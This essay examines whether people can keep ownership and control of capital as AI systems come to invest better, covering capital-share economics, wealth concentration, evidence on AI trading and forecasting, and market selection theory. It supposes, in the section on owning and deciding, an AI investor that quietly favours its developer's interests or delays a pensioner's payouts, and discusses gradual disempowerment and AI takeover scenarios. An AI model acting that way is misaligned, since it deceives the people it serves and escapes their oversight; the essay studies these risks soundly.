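# Whether humans can keep ownership of capital and control of economic decisions when AI systems invest better than they do

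## The question and the assumptions behind it

Capital is everything other than human labour that produces income: machines, buildings, land, computer hardware, software, and shares in the companies that own them. People own the world's capital today, directly or through firms, funds and governments, and make most of the large decisions about its use. AI systems that invest, bargain and run companies better than people do could change either fact. People might remain the owners and grow very rich, gradually lose ownership, or keep legal title while AI systems make all the important decisions.

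Much of the present debate goes back to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. The essay responds to the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book argued that inequality tends to grow over generations until a war or a spendthrift heir resets it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025) think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because full automation would change how accumulating capital affects wages and returns.

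### Why income might flow to the owners of capital

All the income in an economy goes either to workers, as wages (the labour share), or to owners of assets, as profits, rent and interest (the capital share). The US labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century. On a narrower measure, which covers only businesses outside farming, it was 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026).

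The world has added so much machinery since 1900 that capital's share of income might have been expected to climb much further than it did. The usual explanation is that capital and labour are complements, meaning that each needs the other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so extra capital earns less and less, while the better-equipped worker earns more. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new oasis gains by it. If they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, so the owners' combined income shrinks and everyone who drinks benefits. The rich undercut their own returns in much the same way when they accumulated capital in the past.

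The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when relative prices change. In an example from Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so σ is about 2. In the textbook case where σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income moves in proportion to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K/L is capital per worker. As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income therefore falls if σ is below one (capital and labour are complements) and rises if σ is above one (they are substitutes). For example, suppose capital receives 40% of income and capital per worker doubles. If σ is 0.5, the ratio halves and capital's share drops to 25%. If σ is 2, the ratio rises by a factor of about 1.4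 and capital's share rises to about 49%, with every further doubling pushing it closer to 100%.

Most of the evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has so far been below one, which makes them complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found low substitutability to be robust, at least for the United States. They also note that, among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as one would expect of complements.

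Under full automation, machines could do every job that production needs, so human labour would no longer limit output. Robots could build and repair other robots and find work for them, so they would stay useful even as they multiplied. Accumulating more capital would no longer lower returns and raise wages enough to limit the share of income going to the robots' owners, and that share would head towards 100%. People might still work, and Trammell and Patel allow that their wages could be very high in absolute terms, even as a shrinking share of total income.

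Albrecht, also an economist, accepts that AI may make substitution easy and raise capital's share of income a long way, perhaps to 70 or 80%. Reaching 100% is much harder. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow forever. The second requires that one more machine always earn enough to cover its own loss of value plus the 3 to 5% a year that savers want for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware keeps arriving. If it loses 30% a year, which Albrecht finds plausible, an additional machine must always earn more than about 33% a year, no matter how many machines already exist. Scarce land or energy could prevent that. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to become a constraint only late, since the resources' share of world income is now about 5%, but they do not address Albrecht's middle case, in which capital's share rises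 a lot and then settles.

Another objection concerns what people like to buy. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, March 2026), Trammell conceded that the argument from full automation had been "too quick", because some goods, such as concerts, need a human by definition. In his toy model, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1. Even so, labour's share can rise towards 100%, because once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, one more is worth almost nothing, while the supply of human performers stays fixed. Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because he thinks inventors (human or artificial) will keep finding new things for capital to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people with enough horses, cheese and yurts would end up spending everything on singers,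 but they went on to buy new inventions such as cars and smartphones instead.

Nobody has the data to settle this. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said it "could go either way", and the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind argued that the human element matters well beyond singers, such as when a doctor delivers a diagnosis in person. Patel objected that only people care whether a barista is human. People spend some of their income on machine-made goods, and the machine economy has no reason to spend that money on human baristas in return. So if labour's share of income depends on a taste for human company, it will last only if people keep a good part of the world's wealth. Even if Albrecht is right that capital's share stops at 70%, who owns the capital would matter much more than it does now.

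### Who owns it now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution. For wealth it is 0.75, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone's wealth were held as shares in one fund that owned all the world's capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages became a smaller part of income.

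People hold very different kinds of capital, though. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity. Company shares stand to gain far more from automation, and they are concentrated in few hands. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 for these holdings. The true figure is probably higher, because they treat households within each group as equal. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 after full automation, compared with the highest national figure on record, 0.63 for South Africa in 2014. That estimate assumes that everyone saves at the same rate, earns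 the same return, pays tax at the same rate and suffers no shocks to their wealth. Differences in saving and returns would widen the gap further.

### What the argument takes for granted

All of this concerns which people end up with the capital. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replied by writing out the premises that such a conclusion needs. Trammell and Patel had stated some of them: a stable world in which families pass on their wealth, high returns that favour large investors, machines that fully replace labour, and not much redistribution. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, added four that he thought they had left implicit:

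- The world goes on supporting human life and lets people thrive.
- People remain the main holders of capital.
- People stay in control of their decisions and invest more or less rationally, although AI minds have "overmatched" theirs.
- Private property claims hold indefinitely, at any scale.

Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows as "basic math" if one grants the whole list of assumptions, but he questions why anyone should grant them. He argues that if the law lets AI systems own property, those set on earning the best returns will get them and end up with the capital, while if the law forbids it, AI systems will find it hard to do business at all. He also thinks it unwise to expect today's property claims to survive such an upheaval, and notes that Trammell and Patel themselves call for heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as the gentle way of not respecting those claims. The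 AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related complaint in a comment under the original essay, saying that the human share of capital goes to roughly zero by default. The human share is the fraction of all capital that people legally own, directly or through firms, funds and states that they own or govern.

Some of this is unfair to Trammell and Patel, who said plainly that they wanted to explore "what follows if we accept" Piketty's model in a world of AI-driven growth. They treat AI systems as property, so the entrepreneurs of the future are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". They ask what happens if human ownership lasts, and leave open whether it will. Mowshowitz does not show that it won't. He gives each hidden premise a few lines, mostly asking why it should hold. But the premises about ownership, competence and property are separate claims about law, technology and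 human behaviour, and any one of them could fail even if the others hold.

### Owning, deciding and benefiting

Keeping capital can mean keeping ownership, control or benefit. Ownership is the legal claim to an asset and its income. Control is the actual power to decide what is done with the asset, whoever owns it. Benefit depends on whose interests those decisions serve.

Suppose a retired teacher has $400,000 in a pension fund run entirely by an AI investor, meaning an AI system that decides how money is invested. It picks the companies, votes the shares, decides when to sell and writes the annual report she reads. She owns her part of the fund but controls almost none of it. At most, she can move her money to another fund, which may well be run by an AI system too. If the system is aligned with her, meaning it pursues what she wants, her pension arrives on time and grows. If it quietly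 favours companies with ties to its developer, or reinvests every gain and keeps delaying the payouts, she gets little, even though ownership records would look the same in both cases.

People could also benefit without making the decisions or holding the shares. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all capital and AI entrepreneurs compete to put it to use. Citizens receive cash, vote and choose what to consume, but make no decisions about production. They would still have a say only to the extent that they govern the state.

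### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that people would keep the income that might make losing control tolerable. Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee, although nobody designed the economy to provide it. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn a living, and customers can pay because other people pay them for their own work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and wages around 60%. People can also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes or boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think its dependence on human workers and buyers has done more to keep it serving human wants. Once machines do the work, the economy no longer depends on people in this way, and people lose the wages they used to buy coffee.

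In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of the economy and its decisions. Economic growth could remain high throughout. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a version in which AI systems respect human property rights over physical capital. People and AI systems both accumulate capital, and the human share of the economy gradually shrinks to almost nothing even though no one's property is taken.

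In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably meet basic needs, although the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or how markets might stop supplying some goods once sales to humans bring in negligible revenue. They present these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are. Being outbid for resources could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment, because a person whose wealth doubles can still afford less food and shelter if their prices triple.

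*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, distinguishes power over others, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power to achieve things. One party can gain the second kind without making anyone else worse off. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer, for example, leaves the patients better off as well. AI systems could thus grow enormously wealthy without making people poorer, except where both draw on a limited stock, such as easily mined metals. But even without becoming poorer, people could suffer what Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which they no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

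Writers disagree about whether that loss would matter on its own. Mowshowitz would happily let others own whole galaxies if his own life were a thousand times richer and free of ageing and death, provided the arrangement were stable. Kulveit and colleagues think being unable to direct resources towards human ends would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell.

People could lose ownership if AI investors working for themselves or for a few owners earn more than everyone else, if new firms that the public cannot buy into capture most of the growth, if AI systems come to own property themselves, or if courts and governments stop enforcing people's claims to property. They could lose control much earlier, while still legally owning their assets, by handing decisions to AI agents (systems that act without a person carrying out each step) whose work they cannot check, in markets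 that move too fast for any supervisor to follow.

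## How AI investors compare with human investors today

Much of the worry about ownership rests on the idea that AI minds will have "overmatched" human ones, as Mowshowitz put it. How far that has already happened depends on the kind of investing. AI systems have very different records in four tasks that call for different abilities: trading within a fraction of a second, picking stocks from public information, forecasting events and choosing which new companies to fund.

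### Fast trading

Trading programs were faster than people well before chatbots existed. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a change on a screen, while the fastest trading programs respond within millionths of a second. Most of these programs follow narrow rules, and they compete with each other rather than with people.

Slower investors gain little from trading on news. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) studied how the share prices of large US companies moved after headlines in 2026 and found no measurable gain left an hour after a headline appeared.

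Still, being first earns very little on each trade, and a pension fund that holds its shares for ten years loses little to a rival that bought a millisecond sooner. Slower kinds of investing matter more for who ends up owning the world's capital. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can compete in slower investing but not in the fastest trading, because they need seconds or minutes to read reports and reason about them.

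### Picking stocks from public information

The result most favourable to AI comes from a simulation. Ed deHaan of Stanford and three co-authors built an "AI analyst" that adjusted the portfolios of actively managed mutual funds every three months, using only public information such as company accounts, analysts' forecasts and share prices. It was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the researchers retrained it every year on a growing set of past data, with about 170 variables. Fortune (2025) reported that 93% of the adjusted portfolios beat the human managers over the lifetime of their funds. From 1990 to 2020, the average gain was $17.1 million a quarter in market-beating returns. According to Walsh (2025), the researchers found this so hard to believe that they spent a year looking for a mistake,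 but they did not find one.

The model learned only from earlier years, so it could not have seen the outcomes it was predicting. But random forests took their modern form only in 2001. For the first third of the period, the human managers were compared with a model that used a method not yet available to them. The simulation also ignored the effect of the model's trades on market prices. If hundreds of funds had run the same model in 1995, they would have bought the same shares, pushed up the prices and left less for each other to earn. DeHaan and his co-authors treat the $17.1 million as an estimate of what it cost managers to process public information, which is a more modest claim than saying a machine could have earned this much extra for every fund at once.

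In *From Man vs Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues built an AI analyst that forecast share prices better than most human analysts did, especially for complex firms that publish a lot of data. Its advantage shrank over time. Human analysts remained competitive where the critical information required institutional knowledge, for example about a firm's intangible assets.

Language models are harder to test on past data because they may have read about what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after its training data ended, Wang could not reliably tell its guesses from chance.

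Tests can also show a false profit when they get the timing of news wrong. A company may publish its results at 16:05, five minutes after the US stock market closes. Many tests match news to prices by date, so the simulated trader buys at the 16:00 price using news that had not yet been published. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but it lost 0.07% when the test used the correct publication times and traded at the next morning's opening price.

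Leaving out trading costs makes any strategy that trades often look better than it is. In early 2026, 3,505 people gave AI agents real cryptocurrency to trade for 21 days on a platform called DX Terminal Pro. The platform charged 2.3% per trade, so a token had to rise by about 4.8% between purchase and sale for the user to break even. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that only 16% of the accounts finished with a profit.

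Wang designed a test to avoid these traps. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each managed a simulated $100,000, choosing about once a week among 56 large US companies and paying realistic trading costs. They saw each headline only after its publication time. In the "blind" runs, Wang also hid company names and dates to make it harder for the models to recognise the period. The table shows total returns in those runs alongside some simple alternatives.

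| | Rising market, 2 January to 11 November 2026 | Falling market, 2022 | Crash and recovery, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI models (lowest and highest average) | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

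The models lost less than the index in 2022 mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. In 2020 they sold as the market fell and bought back late, a common mistake among amateur investors. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

To look for skill, Wang removed the part of each return that came from holding the market or from favouring well-known styles, such as growth stocks or recent winners. The remainder, called alpha, averaged −2.3% a year across 91 runs, and no single run had an alpha significantly different from zero. The models' trades did about as well as the same trades in random stocks from the same sector. Two of the models did not do significantly worse when they traded without headlines or with headlines about the wrong company.

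These were small and mid-sized models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. Barton and colleagues offer some evidence that they wouldn't, at least in short-term crypto trading. They gave leading models 416 situations from real trading and found no significant differences in the quality of their decisions. Wang also found that luck can hide a good deal of skill, so a ranking based on one run per model means very little. Two runs of the same model with different random starting points ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while only 8.7 points separated the best model from the worst in 2026.

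At least one simulated account beat the market comfortably in 2026, but it ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models the system was meant to use. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August, against 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, although the account's largest fall in that period was also bigger. The system chooses shares largely by their recent gains, which fits Wang's finding that a simple trend-following rule made more than any of the models.

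In live contests the models cannot know the future, but nobody can rerun a trading day. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest that began in November 2025, in which each model traded US shares hourly with a simulated $10,000. Models that could explain finance very well often traded badly.

Barton and colleagues compared AI agents with people more directly. In the summer of 2026 their company ran around a hundred agents at a time on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August, the agents profited on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for human traders with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the human accounts made a profit.

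The agents typically bet five times the money they put up, no matter how much the price had been moving. Their simulated trades left out some real trading costs, so they would probably have done even worse with real money. However, the human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out people who had lost their money and quit. The results are more credible because the company was reporting the failure of its own product.

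Most people who trade individual stocks lose money or do worse than the market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026). An AI agent that trails the index may still do better than its owner would have alone, though both could do better by buying an index fund.

### Forecasting events

Share prices depend on what people expect to happen, so better forecasts should eventually make money. The usual human benchmark for AI forecasts is the superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

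AI systems caught up quickly with professional forecasters in 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between a team of ten professionals and a team of the best bots. In spring 2026 it drew the bot team from 173 entrants and compared the two sides on 99 questions, hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score as −0.26, a difference that could easily be chance.

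The best individuals are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, a separate test with AI and human entrants, supports the same conclusion. In a table from 20 April in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), superforecasters scored 70.9 points and the best AI system, built by the start-up Cassi, scored 67.9. By July, the gap was no longer statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

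Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute extrapolates from those forecasts and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a financial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. It does not apply to the Metaculus contests, in which people and bots answered the same new questions and also performed almost equally well.

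Matching superforecasters is not enough to make money, however. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract is itself a forecast, and entrants can see it before they answer. An entrant can score well by copying the price, but a trader profits only by disagreeing with it and being right. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 entrants by 11 August. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

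Some start-ups say their AI systems already beat the market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another company, FutureSearch, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. Alexander believes both claims, and notes that an AI system can bet on hundreds of small markets a week, while a person may need hours to study one.

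These are the founders' own accounts, though, and Alexander heard them at a prediction-market conference, which people whose bots had lost everything had less reason to attend. The Kalshi founder said he could not repeat his results, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems had started competing for the rest.

Alexander guessed in July that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such systems.

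AI forecasters may not get much further ahead of human ones. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much depends on chance and good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. If they are right, the main advantage of AI forecasts will be that they are cheaper. One from FutureSearch cost Alexander $8 and took five minutes, while a team of human superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. The lower price could still change investing a good deal, since a fund could afford a careful forecast for every company it considers.

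### Choosing new ventures

There is little direct evidence on venture investing. It is the hardest of the four tasks to test, because an investor who backs a new company may wait ten years to find out whether it was a good idea, and an AI system that picked start-ups in 2023 would be obsolete long before anyone could score its choices.

Long-range forecasts are a rough substitute. Alexander asked two AI systems about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the US infection rate would halve by 2040, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. FutureSearch's answer cited 212 sources and covered the biology, the project's timetable and budget, and whether people would use nasal sprays regularly. An investment firm might ask a junior analyst for similar work. The three forecasts are close,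 but they could all be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040.

New companies also tend to be unusual, so an AI system may have few similar cases to learn from. When the same two systems put the chance of a particular US–China treaty on AI at 1% and 2.2%, Alexander, who wants such a treaty, decided that they were probably not good at that kind of question. That may have been wishful thinking, but the same doubt applies to forecasts about a company whose product nobody has sold before. Most of such a company's assets are intangible, and Cao and colleagues found that human analysts did best, relative to AI, on companies like that. A venture investor also has to persuade the founders to take the money and negotiate the terms, which no forecasting contest measures.

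More AI trading could make it harder to direct money to long-term projects. Company managers use share prices to help decide what to build. Huang and You (2026), who studied US mutual funds from 2010 to 2023, raise the possibility that AI-driven trading makes prices follow near-term earnings more closely and carry less information about the distant future.

### How much people have already handed over

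Investors are adopting AI trading agents before there is proof that the agents do better than people. In late September 2026, the US broker Robinhood began offering them to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford shares or to run a strategy overnight. The agent trades from its own account. Customers can cap the size of its trades and require it to ask before each one, but both controls are optional.

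More than 150,000 customers, only about 0.5% of Robinhood's total, had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. If they all came from those accounts, each would average about 200 a day, so the figure may include more than completed trades.

Interactive Brokers, another large US broker, now lets eligible clients authorise AI agents to trade shares and options worldwide without confirming each order (Chen 2026, *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries*). The chief executive of the cryptocurrency data company Nansen predicted that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028 (Ang 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). Hedge funds disclose much less about how they choose their positions. Alexander wonders why the trading firm Jane Street needs to build its own data centre,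 but outsiders cannot tell from a data centre whether people or models make the firm's final decisions.

Professional traders are more sceptical. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that traders who spoke to the trade publication WatersTechnology in November expect to keep their jobs for a while. They point to the risk of agents going rogue and to the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this, but both reasons could hold even if AI systems became better at choosing investments. For example, a bank might accept slightly lower returns to avoid a disastrous trade.

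Robinhood's executives say the agents will give ordinary customers tools comparable to those on Wall Street. But better tools cannot make everyone beat the market. Investors as a group own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return, and one investor can beat it only if another falls short. If millions of customers use the same few models, much of any advantage will cancel out. Customers will also have to pay for their agents' computing, although Robinhood is offering its cheapest model free until the end of the year.

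AI agents can take over many investment decisions well before they make them better than people do. As of December 2026, machines are clearly better than people only at fast trading. The best AI forecasters are about as good as the best human ones, and much cheaper. A statistical model picked stocks better than most fund managers in a simulation of past markets, but nobody has shown that language models can beat an index fund. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems choose new ventures better than people do, either.

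## How a gap in investment returns changes who owns wealth

If AI systems come to invest better than people do, how fast wealth changes hands will depend on how much higher their returns are. Whether people as a group lose any wealth will depend on whose money the AI systems invest.

### Two pools of wealth

Suppose all capital sits in two pools, one that people own and one that AI systems own. Let g_H be the net growth rate of the human pool and g_A that of the AI pool. Net means the yearly return minus whatever the owners spend, both as a fraction of the pool. After t years, the ratio of human to AI wealth equals its starting value multiplied by

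exp((g_H − g_A)t)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If people start with 99% of the wealth, the ratio starts at 99. They are down to half when it reaches 1, which takes ln(99), or about 4.6, divided by the gap between the growth rates. The table gives the number of years until the human share falls from 99% to various levels.

| AI pool's lead in net growth | To 90% | To 50% | To 10% | To 1% |
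|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points a year | 80 | 153 | 226 | 306 |
| 10 points | 24 | 46 | 68 | 92 |
| 30 points | 8 | 15 | 23 | 31 |

The decline is easy to miss at first because it starts slowly. If people start with 99% of wealth and the gap is 3 percentage points, they still own 83% after a century but only 20% after two. Starting with 99.9% instead delays the date when they own only half by 77 years if the gap is 3 points, and by less than 8 years if it is 30.

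Shares of wealth depend only on the gap in returns, so people can lose their majority while growing much richer. If the human pool grows by 5% a year, it is about 2,100 times larger at the end of those 153 years. People would lose relative power but live very comfortably, unless the prices of land and energy rose faster than their wealth.

AI systems' wealth can grow faster than people's even if AI systems are no better at investing. If both earn an 8% annual return, but people spend 4% of their wealth each year and AI systems spend 1%, the AI systems' wealth grows 3 percentage points faster.

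Better AI investing can reduce the human share of wealth only if AI systems own some wealth themselves. That might begin with, for example, a company that has no human shareholders. If people own everything, better AI investing only moves wealth from some people to others. A family whose AI investor beat everyone else's by 3 percentage points a year could go from 1% of the world's wealth to half of it in 153 years, but people would still own all of it.

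The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the gap stays constant. On present evidence, a gap due to skill could even favour people, since the language models that Wang tested trailed the market by 2.3% a year after adjustment for investing style. Any AI lead might also shrink as the AI pool grew, because an investor who owns most of the market can hardly beat it. Economists have studied this second problem for decades, with a focus on human traders.

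### Whether markets reward better forecasts

The market selection hypothesis holds that markets shift wealth to investors with more accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace it to informal arguments about firms. The economist Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms survive if they make profits, whether through reasoning or luck, and that they need only do better than their actual rivals, however poorly those rivals perform. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business that happens to behave as if it were maximising its returns will gain the resources to expand, while others lose theirs. By the 1960s, economists were applying the idea to investors, arguing that those who forecast prices better than average would get richer and that their growing trades would push prices closer to assets' true values.

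Alchian's point about rivals implies that human investors could keep investing as well as they do now and still end up with a smaller share of wealth if AI systems that invest better entered the market.

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) offers an apparent counterexample. In its model, noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, misjudge how much returns vary, so they take too much risk and earn higher average returns. If their trades do not affect prices, they can end up with a large share of all wealth with a probability close to one, even though they spend more than rational investors.

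However, most investors can lose money even when the average return is high. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets on heads pay even money. A gambler who bets half of her wealth every round earns an average of 10% a round, and the average wealth of an enormous crowd of such gamblers grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 rounds. Yet the typical gambler is left with only about 3% of her money, because a few very lucky people hold nearly all the wealth. In a crowd of fixed size, even the luckiest gamblers eventually lose nearly everything if they keep betting this way.

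Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, think De Long and his co-authors made a mistake of this kind by letting the number of traders go to infinity before letting time run on. In a simpler model, they show that reversing the order reverses the result. They also object to De Long's fixed prices, because if noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their errors and better-informed investors could profit by betting against them.

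Over many rounds, a gambler's wealth depends on the average growth of its logarithm. The Kelly rule (1956) is to bet in whatever way maximises that average. For the 60% coin, this means betting 20% of one's wealth each time. The average gain is only 4% a round, but after 100 rounds the typical gambler has about 7.5 times her starting wealth. In a market where people can buy a claim on each possible outcome, the rule simplifies to dividing one's money among the outcomes in proportion to how likely one thinks each is. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) describe an investor who does this as betting her beliefs.

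### The survival index

Two theorems support the hypothesis. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately drive out those who do not. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. In these economies, survival depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. Traders give up claims on futures they consider almost impossible in return for more wealth in the futures they expect, so those with accurate beliefs hold claims on the future that occurs.

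Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two factors in a survival index:

index = ln β − I

Here β, the discount factor, measures patience. A trader with a β of 0.98 values satisfaction next year at 98% of the same satisfaction now. I is the relative entropy, which measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. It is the sum of p × ln(p/b) over all outcomes, where p is an outcome's true probability and b is the probability the trader assigns to it. It is zero for correct beliefs and larger for worse ones. Any trader whose index is lower than another's eventually vanishes, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero.

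Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening each year. An AI system knows this, but people think the chance is 50%. Their error is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. If the AI system and the people are equally patient and bet according to their beliefs, the wealth-share formula applies with a gap of 2 percentage points a year. People who start with 99% of the wealth will own half of it after about 228 years, or after 19 years if they make a bet like this every month.

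In the same example, the better investor gains less as it comes to own most of the wealth. The price of a claim that pays $1 if the event happens is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. While people own 99%, the claim costs 50.1 cents. The AI system's share of all wealth then grows by about 2% a year, and the human share shrinks by only about 0.04%. Once the AI system owns 99%, the claim costs 59.9 cents. The AI system's share then barely grows, while the people who still bet against it lose 2% a year. The gap between the two growth rates stays the same throughout.

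People could stop losing their share of wealth to AI investors if they stopped betting against market prices. In the model that Easley and colleagues use, an investor who spreads her money across outcomes in proportion to their market prices keeps exactly the same share of total wealth, whatever happens.

A more patient investor can drive out a more accurate one. Suppose the AI system spends 4% of its wealth a year and the mistaken person spends 1%. The AI system's index is ln(0.96), or −0.041, and the person's is ln(0.99) − 0.02, or −0.030. Because the person's index is higher, the person drives out the AI system, and the price settles permanently at the wrong value of 50 cents.

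Real investors also learn. Easley and colleagues study "no-regret" algorithms, which assume nothing about how the world works and adjust their bets to keep up with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Such an algorithm can do almost as well as possible and still see its share of wealth shrink toward zero if it competes with a Bayesian learner whose candidate theories include the true one. The decline slows over time. With two possible outcomes, the number of rounds has to grow roughly a hundredfold for the algorithm's wealth to fall tenfold relative to the Bayesian's. But if even the closest of the Bayesian's theories is slightly wrong, the Bayesian's share shrinks toward zero instead. An AI system that was certain of a slightly wrong theory could therefore lose to people who learn more slowly but are more open-minded.

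### Where the result fails

Even where the theorem holds, selection may take too long to matter. The 2008 paper *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* tested the idea with realistic numbers and called the process "excessively slow". Selection also depended on investors having the same preferences. If their preferences differed even slightly, an investor who was persistently and badly wrong could come to dominate.

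Incomplete markets cause a different problem, because accurate investors may have no way to bet against inaccurate ones. Blume and Easley construct a case with a single asset that doubles in value each period. One buyer knows this, and the other believes it will triple. No security lets the first buyer profit from the second's mistake. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return. The two start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the accurate buyer has less than 2% of the combined total. Real markets are incomplete too, since nobody can buy a claim on most of the things that might happen to an economy.

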